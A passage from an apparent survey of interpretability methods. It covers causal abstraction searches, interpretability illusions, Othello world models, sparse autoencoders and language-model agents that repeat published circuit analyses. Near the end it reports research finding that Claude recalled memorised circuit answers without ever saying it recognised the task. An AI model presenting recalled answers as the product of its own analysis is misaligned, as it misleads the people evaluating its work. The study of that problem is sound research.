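Researchers had a similar debate about how powerful a probe should be. They proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, using a linear map when there is reason to expect a linear representation and otherwise making a similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

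### Patching through an unused path

A linear swap can also produce the predicted answer without directly controlling the intended variable. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping a subspace can change the output through a parallel path instead. They call this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how this can happen. Its output is 2B + C, which equals the input x:

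| Neuron | Normal value | Weight in the output | Base, x = 1 | Source, x = 5 | Base after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | x | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Output** | | | **1** | **5** | **5** |

Only C normally carries x to the output. A contains the same information but has no effect, while B could affect the output but is always 0. Patching either A or B alone leaves the output at 1.

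The last column shows a patch along the direction halfway between A and B. It replaces the sum A + B, which is 1 on the base, with its source value of 5. The difference A − B stays at 1, so A becomes 3 and B becomes 2. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x. This holds for every pair of inputs, so this direction, like C, has an IIA of 100%.

Optimisation may even select a misleading direction. In this network, one mixture of all three neurons moves the output about 2.1 times as far as patching C does. A loss that rewards larger shifts towards the target would favour that mixture, which could help explain the oversized effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. The matches in wide random networks may have a similar cause, since some directions there will happen to vary with the desired variable, others will affect the output, and the search can combine them.

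In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than a fundamental flaw in the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. *What Is Causal About Causal Models and Representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) also makes the point about definitions. Atticus Geiger, a co-lead author on the DAS paper, co-wrote both the critique and the reply.

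Rewriting the example with u = A + B and v = A − B shows why the definition matters. The output is then u − v + C. On ordinary inputs, u, v and C all equal x, so u and v cancel. In these coordinates, u contains x and affects the output, and the patch breaks the cancellation. In the original coordinates, the same patch switches on a neuron that the network never uses.

Both descriptions are mathematically correct. Someone who counts u as a cause because changing it changes the output can accept the match, while someone who requires the network to use that path on ordinary inputs can reject it. The patched activations (3, 2, 1) never occur naturally, so the match is weak evidence about how the network normally computes its answer, although the direction would still work for controlling the output.

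### Several explanations of the same network

Even without unused paths, a perfect match may not be unique. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of that network.

How many explanations fit depends on the criterion. Suppose a network has to decide whether exactly one of p and q is true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has four hidden neurons:

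A = max(0, p + q)

B = max(0, p + q − 1)

C = max(0, p − q)

D = max(0, q − p)

output = A − 2B + C + D

It answers "true" if the output is above 0.5, and it gets every case right:

| p, q | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four neurons have 16 subsets. To test each subset as a circuit, we set all the other neurons to zero:

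| Criterion | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|
| Right answer in all four cases | 6 |
| Right answers, and every neuron is necessary | 2 (A with B, and C with D) |
| Same output value as the full network in all four cases | 1 (the full network) |

The two smallest circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms. The first, made of neurons A and B, counts how many inputs are true and subtracts two if both are. In the second, C detects p without q, and D detects q without p. Either circuit explains every answer but leaves out half of what the network does. The strictest criterion gives a unique result only by returning the whole network.

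Some differences between explanations are harmless, such as a rotation of the axes within a swapped subspace. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out which reversible changes are harmless when a representation's coordinates are grouped into blocks, one for each concept. Any reversible change within a block preserves the causal meaning, even if it is non-linear. Reordering the coordinates is also safe, provided that researchers keep track of which ones belong to each concept. Any other reversible change destroys the match for at least one causal model built on those blocks, though it may preserve the match for others.

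Their simplest example has two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, for two separate concepts. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and y₂, which equals x₂. No information is lost, but setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the value of y₂, so an intervention on the first concept depends on the second.

This suggests that a non-linear map isn't a problem as long as it keeps the concepts separate. The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues mixes them, since every coordinate contains the code for the entire input. But Zaghw and colleagues assume that the original blocks have the right causal meaning, so a researcher can't use their theorem to decide whether a search found the right blocks.

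### Controls for false matches

A high IIA on new inputs does establish that swapping the chosen subspace changes the output as predicted, at least for inputs like those in the test. To conclude that the network itself uses the proposed variable, researchers have to rule out other explanations, and no single control covers them all:

| Control | False match it can detect | What can still go wrong |
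|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on an untrained network | One that comes from the freedom of the search | The trained network may contain the variable without using it |
| Test on entirely new names or objects | One that relies on memorised inputs | The map may compute the variable itself |
| Compare maps of increasing complexity | One that only a very flexible map can produce | Researchers have no agreed limit on complexity |
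| Test rival causal models with the same map | One that doesn't distinguish between explanations | The right causal model may not be among those tested |
| Compare patched activations with ordinary ones | One that depends on an unused path | Ordinary-looking activations don't guarantee the right path |

Another control comes from research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied the idea to causal interventions in *CausalGym*. If a search does almost as well on a meaningless variable as on the proposed one, its score on the proposed variable is weak evidence for the proposal.

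These controls work best together. In the Pythia experiment, the random-network test alone would have cast doubt on the flexible map's perfect score for the trained model. But only the trained model's match still held on new names, which distinguished it from the random network.

The controls can also fail because the search itself went badly. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment on five separately trained versions of Pythia, one version learned the task, but neither the linear nor the neural network map matched it well. They suspect they hadn't trained the neural network map well enough. On a random model, they had seen the loss level off between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then suddenly drop. If they had stopped the search on that plateau, they would have recorded a failed match for a network and causal model whose match later reached 100%.

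## What happens when the hypothesis is wrong

Stopping a search too early is only one way to get a low IIA from a correct hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues complain in their survey that a failed search doesn't show what is wrong. Researchers can test for each possible cause, but every test makes an assumption of its own:

| Cause of a low score | Test | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or token | Search in other places | The network has the variable somewhere |
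| Too few dimensions | Enlarge the subspace | The extra freedom doesn't create a false match |
| Failed optimisation | Train longer, or from other starting points | A better solution exists |
| Non-linear code | Use a more flexible map | The map doesn't compute the variable itself |
| Hypothesis true of only some inputs | Look at which swaps fail | The failures follow a pattern |
| Wrong variable | Try another variable | Someone has thought of the right one |

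The first three tests mostly require computing time. The others are harder, partly because different causes can look alike. In one well-known case, researchers blamed a failure on a non-linear code, but the cause turned out to be a poor choice of variable.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of legal moves. Its input did not include the board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

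To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% error rate on a network with random weights. A small MLP got only 1.7% wrong. When the researchers edited the activations until the MLP read a different board, the network's moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

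Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code in the same network by changing the labels. These are the accuracies they report for the best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

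"Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so this is the more useful fact for it to store.

Some arithmetic shows why the first set of labels hid the code. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The colour of the disc then depends on whether s and t agree:

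| Next to move | Owner of the disc | s | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe computes a score of the form a·s + b·t + c. Both s and t average zero over the two black rows, and also over the two white rows, so the average score is c for both colours. Therefore, no choice of weights can put both black rows above a threshold and both white rows below it. An MLP can separate the colours by computing, for example, max(0, s + t − 1) + max(0, −s − t − 1), which is 1 for black and 0 for white.

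In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that the original MLP probe learned a combination like this. If so, part of the computation happened in the probe, and the researchers attributed the resulting non-linearity to the network.

Nanda found the better labels by studying the network's layers and neurons rather than by testing a list of variables. He expected networks to store information linearly, so the first result made him suspicious. He took one game, changed its last move to make a particular square illegal, and patched between the two versions to see which layers and neurons mattered for that square. While studying neurons, he noticed that some were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse at even-numbered moves.

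This led him to train separate linear probes on odd and even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and each worked fairly well on the other's moves once he flipped its output. He got the main results in about 20 hours. The patching required only two games and a score, with no guess about colours, but he had to infer "mine" and "yours" himself from one neuron's strange behaviour.

To check that the network uses this code, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the new directions to change who owned a disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 from edits based on the MLP probe. This check is necessary because a code can be easy to read without being a mediator. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports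 that one-layer Othello networks also encode the board linearly but don't use that information to choose moves.

Even the better hypothesis is incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's representation of the board in this half of the game still reduces the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits, including simpler ones that can find legal moves late in the game without the full board.

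### A doubtful variable with a perfect score

The original linear probes performed badly enough to prompt further investigation, but a search can also return a perfect score for a variable that the network may not have computed, as Geiger and colleagues found in their language inference experiment with BERT.

The main causal model has one variable for negation and one for whether the word in the first sentence implies the word that replaces it in the second, as "taxi" implies "car". Negation reverses the answer, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments". The table gives the best IIA across three subspace sizes, measured on the training data:

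| Variables in the causal model | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and the relation between the words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Relation between the words | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The result doesn't show that layer 9 stores the relation, because swapping both words would have exactly the same effect on the answer if layer 9 stored only the two words and later layers computed the relation.

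Geiger and colleagues therefore searched inside the subspace. They froze the rotation that had found the relation and trained a second rotation on top of it to find one word's identity in half the dimensions. The second rotation scored 0.97 to 0.98, so they concluded that BERT stores the two words and not the relation.

This is more convincing when the source inputs make the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose the base words are "dog" and "poodle", and the source words are "animal" and "mammal". The first word doesn't imply the second in either pair, so copying the relation leaves the answer unchanged. Copying the word "mammal" into the base gives "dog" and "mammal", which changes the answer.

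However, the paper's supplement is ambiguous, and it suggests that the source pairs may have kept the first word of the base. If so, copying the relation from a source such as "dog" and "mammal" has the same effect as copying the second word, and the high score doesn't show whether the subspace stores the relation or the second word. The second search also covered only layer 9, so BERT could still compute the relation in a later layer.

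### Sorting inputs by where a causal model holds

Many searches end with a score well above chance but well below 1. Li, Tan and colleagues argue in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that researchers should then look at which swaps succeed. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable with any method, such as DAS.
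3. Patch every input into every other one, and link two inputs if the result matches the causal model in both directions. Then find a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs have a link. Remove it and repeat if necessary.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either labels that people supply or the network's internal features.

Finding the largest possible group is too slow in general, so the algorithm starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds others one at a time. This method sorts prompts by whether a particular causal model works, whereas the clustering by Rai and colleagues sorts them by the connections they rely on.

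Li, Tan and colleagues first tried it on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C". Each letter stands for whether two tokens in the input match or differ. They began with a causal model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a direction in layer 7, at a token before the end of the prompt, with an IIA of about 0.78.

The inputs formed two groups. "A and B" was false throughout one and true throughout the other. This makes sense if the direction carries only C:

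| "A and B" in base | "A and B" in source | C in source | Target (the source's answer) | Answer if only C moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | False | False |
| True | True | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True | **False** |
| True | False | False | False | **True** |

Swaps within a group always succeed, and swaps between groups fail whenever C is false in the source. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, 3 in 16 swaps fail. The IIA would then be about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78, so these failures could account for a score that seemed to mean the hypothesis was roughly right.

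The researchers then treated "A and B" as a separate variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at one location and less well at an earlier one. Sorting the inputs at the earlier location separated them by A, which gave the researchers the last part of the formula. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

They call this recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but they had written the formula themselves, so they already had the truth values of A, B and C to compare with the groups. With an unfamiliar task, it would be much harder to see what the members of a group have in common.

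Their next test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model, on prompts that list ten people filling containers with liquids and then ask who filled one of the containers. The causal model's variable is the position in the list of the correct group, meaning the person, container and liquid that the question is about. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were linked. The well-explained inputs mainly asked about the first three groups or the last one, so the position hypothesis works near the ends of the list but fails in the middle. Other researchers had already found this pattern by checking each position.

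Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90% on inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on inputs selected by one that used features from a sparse autoencoder. The network's activations therefore contain information about where the hypothesis holds that the position does not provide.

The third test is less informative. Li, Tan and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for the language that people speak in a city. It scored only 14.3% on new examples. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no information about language would also score highly. The groups show that the method fails between languages, but their high scores aren't evidence that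 the subspace works within each group.

The Gemma groups have less of this problem, since moving from the first position to the last changes the right answer. A researcher who finds a group with a high IIA should therefore check how many of its swaps were expected to change the answer. The method also needs many runs. Testing 512 prompts against each other in both directions, as in the Gemma experiment, takes 261,632 patches.

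### Testing rival algorithms for months and weekdays

Sorting inputs doesn't help when two algorithms predict the same answer for every swap. Researchers then need an experiment for which the predictions differ. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) designed one for Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

Language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, and small transformers trained on modular addition use circular representations to compute it. A natural hypothesis is that Llama finds the month six months after August by starting at August and moving six steps around a circle of twelve. The rival hypothesis is that it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 as in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February.

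DAS located the calculation but couldn't distinguish between the two hypotheses. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. Both hypotheses predict these results. If we replace April with October in "two months after April", the answer should be December whether Llama moves around a circle or adds 2 to 10.

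Two findings suggested that the model was using ordinary addition. The DAS results for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums were very similar, although the researchers had run a separate search for each. They also found no circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the calculation.

The decisive experiment moved the result of a months question into an addition prompt of the form "a + b =". The two hypotheses predict different numbers for some questions:

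| Months question | Number expected from a circle of twelve | Number expected from ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after January | 3 | 3 |
| Three months after December | 3 | 15 |
| Six months after August | 2 | 14 |

Llama produced the number expected from ordinary addition in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. It never produced a month. Most of the evidence for choosing between the hypotheses has to come from the last two questions, because the first fits both.

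The experiment also helps explain Llama's mistakes. When Llama answered a months question wrongly, 63% of the patches still produced the correct sum, so the error often arises when Llama converts the sum to a month. In the other direction, moving the result of 6 + 8 into a months question should produce "February". Such patches gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks, and on the months task they did so about as often as Llama normally answers correctly.

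Feucht and colleagues then looked at how Llama stores the sum. They trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles on which positions repeat at a fixed interval. For example, 4 and 14 have the same position on the circle with an interval of 10. The circles they found had intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and none had an interval of 7, 12 or 24. Changing positions on these circles also changed Llama's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to make the changes ten times stronger than the original signal, and they acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

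Llama does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't appear to use that circle for the addition. A researcher who had examined only the representations could easily have settled on the wrong algorithm.

### What these diagnostics need from the researcher

These diagnostics partly address Mueller and colleagues' complaint, because individual swaps can show which inputs a hypothesis fails on and sometimes suggest the missing variable. But they help only when some swaps fail and others succeed. If nearly all the non-trivial swaps fail, there may be no useful pattern. The relation in layer 9 of BERT scored 1.00, so sorting would have put every input in one group. Geiger and colleagues could question that variable only because they had another one to test.

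Li, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a task and a causal model chosen in advance. They describe it as a structured search over programs rather than automatic interpretation. Most of their hypotheses had a single variable, and they expect large, well-explained groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

The Othello network shows how much sorting could help a researcher who started with the wrong variable. Suppose DAS looks for the colour of a disc but finds the direction for "mine" and "yours". If black moves next in the source, a black disc counts as "mine". Copying "mine" into a base where white moves next turns the disc white, but the causal model predicts black. Swaps should therefore succeed when the same player moves next in both positions, and fail when the players differ and the disc affects which moves are legal.

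Sorting should then separate odd-numbered moves from even-numbered ones, the same clue that Nanda got from a single neuron. A classifier could confirm this split if someone had thought to label the player to move. The researcher would still have to realise that the network can use the same code, "mine" and "yours", for both players.

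## Generating hypotheses automatically

In the Othello network, someone had to think of "mine" and "yours" before any search could find them. Some researchers try to avoid this step by learning candidate units from the activations alone and testing their effects afterwards. Others use language models to propose explanations and run the experiments. Both approaches require less from the researcher at the start, but they usually still need a hypothesis later.

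### Finding units without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. In a common version, it turns a vector h into a list of non-negative numbers z, then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction, and each entry of z, known as a feature, is the amount of that direction in h. There are usually many more features than neurons. Over a large collection of text, training minimises

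L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second pushes most of the features to zero, and λ sets its strength. The directions must have a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions to compensate. The loss does not involve a task, a label or the network's output.

For example, suppose that a network has two neurons with the values (3, 4), and the autoencoder can use three directions of length 1:

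| Combination | Rebuilt vector | Sum of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 7 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 5 |

Both combinations are exact, so the autoencoder uses the second, which has the lower penalty. But if the later layers read only the first neuron, the direction that matters is (1, 0), and the autoencoder gives it a value of 0 on this input. Setting the feature for (0.6, 0.8) to zero would change the output, but it would also erase the value of the second neuron, which the network never uses. A feature for (0, 1) might help reconstruct other vectors, but patching it would not change the output.

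Researchers therefore have to patch the features to find out which ones are mediators, as they would with neurons. They also have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading texts that activate it and forming a new hypothesis about what those texts have in common.

The set of features isn't unique either. Zaghw and colleagues note that a concept with one feature in a small autoencoder may be split across several more specific features in a larger one. For instance, a punctuation feature might become separate features for commas and full stops. Patching one of these would change only part of the concept.

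### Autoencoder features against DAS and single neurons

One part of the MIB benchmark tests how well different units capture a known variable. Mueller and colleagues wrote a causal model for each task and kept only the examples the network answered correctly. They compared directions learned by DAS with single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and the features of publicly available autoencoders. As a baseline, they swapped the entire vector.

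The table shows the IIA in per cent for some of the variables. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Units swapped | Position of the right option, simple questions, Gemma-2 2B | Position of the right option, science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
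| Single neurons | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| Autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Entire vector | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

The benchmark has results for both neurons and autoencoder features in 16 combinations of model and variable. Neurons had the higher average in all 16, by about seven points. In the best layer, autoencoder features scored one point higher than neurons in three combinations. DAS had a higher average than neurons in 15 of the 16, also by about seven points.

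For the position of the correct option, swapping autoencoder features in their best layer worked less well than swapping the entire vector. This may be partly because an autoencoder never reconstructs a vector perfectly, and swapping features can't transfer the part it leaves out.

Mueller and colleagues expected DAS to perform best, because it alone learns its directions from the causal model. More surprisingly, the autoencoders' features were no better than plain neurons, despite the extra training. This counts against using autoencoders to find a variable someone has already named. It is weaker evidence against using them to find variables nobody has thought of, which the benchmark doesn't test.

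The comparison also depends on the prior hypothesis, because Mueller and colleagues selected the autoencoders' features with a mask they trained on the causal model's outputs.

All the methods did poorly on the carry, with Gemma at chance level and Llama only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the networks may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. The autoencoder features could not show which explanation is right, because the mask was used only to search for a carry and gave no information about what the networks compute instead.

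### Learning the causal model itself

A more ambitious approach is to learn the variables and the connections between them together. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) do this by assuming that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors. A factor summarises some earlier neurons and passes the summary on to some later ones. The factors serve as the variables in a causal model.

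Here is a small invented case with two factors. Factor A influences neurons 4 and 5, and factor B influences neurons 5 and 6.

| Earlier neuron | Factors it feeds | Later neurons it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4, 5 |
| 2 | A and B | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | B | 5, 6 |

The method has to recover the middle column from the last one. Neuron 1 feeds only A, so it affects exactly the neurons that A influences, and the same is true of neuron 3 and B. Neuron 2 affects every neuron that neurons 1 and 3 affect, which marks it as a mixture.

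Saulus and colleagues call neurons 1 and 3 anchors. Neurons 4 and 6 are anchors on the receiving side, because each responds to only one factor. They proved that if every factor has an anchor on each side, only one grouping fits the graph, apart from the order of the factors. Without neurons 1 and 3, we would see only that neuron 2 affects neurons 4, 5 and 6, and a single factor would explain that just as well.

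In practice the graph is unknown too, so training learns it along with the factors. It looks for the factors that best predict each neuron's value from earlier neurons, subject to constraints that rule out loops, require anchors and limit the number of connections. The researcher doesn't propose an algorithm, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that could easily fail in a real network:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
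|---|---|
| A few factors carry all the influence between neurons | The network may not condense its computation into so few summaries |
| Every factor has anchors on both sides | Every neuron may take part in several concepts |
| No effects cancel exactly | Some components may cancel each other out |
| The researcher knows the number of factors | Nobody knows it for an unfamiliar task |

The method also recovers each factor's values only up to a relabelling. If a factor stores whether a number is even, the method doesn't determine which of the factor's values means "even". For factors with many values, the relabelling can be any one-to-one function, unless the researcher also assumes some of the relationships are linear.

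Saulus and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems that satisfy the assumptions. With linear relationships on at least one side of the factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. In some experiments they also scrambled the factors with random rotations, and the scrambled versions still scored between 0.58 and 0.70. The learned factors are therefore better than arbitrary mixtures of the right information, but by less than one would expect from the 0.83 average alone. With non-linear relationships on both sides, the average fell to 0.63.

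They also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, then looked for three factors among each network's 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that allows for non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6, 0.32 for divisibility by 3, and at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

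The result for 2 is good evidence that the networks track whether a number is even. The result for 3 is much weaker evidence than the comparison with 7 suggests. Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so divisibility by 3 and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.63. A factor that contained only the network's final answer would therefore score about twice the observed 0.32. For divisibility by 2, such a factor would score 0.45, well below the observed 0.80.

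Saulus and colleagues say these results are hard to interpret because the networks may use another strategy that works only up to one million. They could name the factors only by comparing them with properties they had already thought of. They didn't test whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as expected, and leave that to future work. For now, the method produces candidate causal models for small networks, and researchers have to name and test the variables.

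### A language model as the researcher

Language models can take over the work of proposing what a component might do. They have been trained on the interpretability literature and can write code. An agent is a language model that can also call tools and use the results to decide what to try next.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and asked it to repeat six published circuit analyses:

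| Network | Task | Groups in the published explanation | Attention heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 2 | 8 (plus 4 MLPs) |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-2 medium | Colour of a listed object | 3 | 27 |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 |
| LLaMA-7B | Object in a box | 4 | 64 |

The agent received 20 prompts and the list of components in the circuit, then studied the components one by one. It could patch a component, see where a head attends, or convert an intermediate vector into next-token probabilities. In each round it reviewed the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Once it had described every component, Claude grouped those with similar roles.

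Over three runs per task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each component it analysed. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of results for each component and asked for a description in a single response. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged which published description each answer matched best.

The agent and the one-shot baseline scored about the same. Both came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. The judge had to pick from the published list, which makes some tasks easy. Greater-Than has only two groups, so random guessing would be right half the time.

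The extra experiments may not have improved the descriptions. Another explanation, from Haklay and colleagues, is that the score depends only on the final answer. The agent often checked whether a role carried over to new kinds of prompt. For a head in the IOI circuit, for example, it tried sentences about talking instead of giving. The one-shot system couldn't do this, but an untested guess scores as well as a tested one if both match the published description.

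Some of the published descriptions may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is still a strong tendency for a head that can attend to any earlier token, and the head could behave more consistently on IOI prompts. But a system that accurately reported the mixed behaviour might lose points.

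They found a similar problem in the circuit that Prakash and colleagues described for tracking objects in boxes. Several heads in the group that supposedly fetches the object did not consistently do so.

### Remembering the answer

Claude may also have memorized some of the answers during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed specific heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

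Claude's recognition of the task would have been easy to miss. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. It also made mistakes, even though it could recite the findings. For the box-tracking task, it didn't appear to recall the paper but guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Tasks like these have only a few plausible mechanisms, so a good guess can be mistaken for a result of the analysis.

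To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed with noise up to α = 0.7, but above that it fell sharply for both the agent and the one-shot system. The noise should have made little difference if Claude had worked purely from memory, so both systems must have used the results to some extent.

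The flat stretch before the drop is ambiguous, because Claude might have recovered the pattern from the noisy data or might have filled the gaps from memory. Suppose an experiment gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, and shuffling moves that 0.6 to a random token. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.18 and the random token gets about 0.42. The random token changes from prompt to prompt, but the right name still stands out, so a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing a few prompts.

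### Scoring groups by swapping their members

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the network. They exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), and separately those that determine what it passes on (OV). For each exchange they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which grows as the network's predictions move further from the original ones. The distance between heads 1 and 2 is

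d(1, 2) = ½ ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit, with the best run in brackets.

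| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colour of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Object in a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

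The published groups always score higher than random ones, which suggests that the test measures something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings with a higher score also tended to agree more with the published one. But even the published groups score no higher than 0.21. Either the heads within a group are only loosely interchangeable, or the test is a poor measure of shared function. Two heads in different layers might perform the same function with different weights, because they receive different inputs. Two heads with little influence on the output would also appear interchangeable whatever they do, since exchanging them would barely change the predictions.

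The test also doesn't assess the descriptions, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly but gave every group the wrong role would score the same as one that also got the roles right. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and its most practical use may be choosing the best of several runs.

### Circuits whose roles are known

Networks with built-in mechanisms avoid both the memorisation problem and the unreliable answer key. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took 84 networks from InterpBench, leaving out IOI, and labelled each component's role by reading the program behind it. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 163 components. The average circuit has only two, and the largest has ten.

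Their agent, HyVE, works through the components of a circuit one at a time:

1. Observe: run code to inspect the component's activations or attention.
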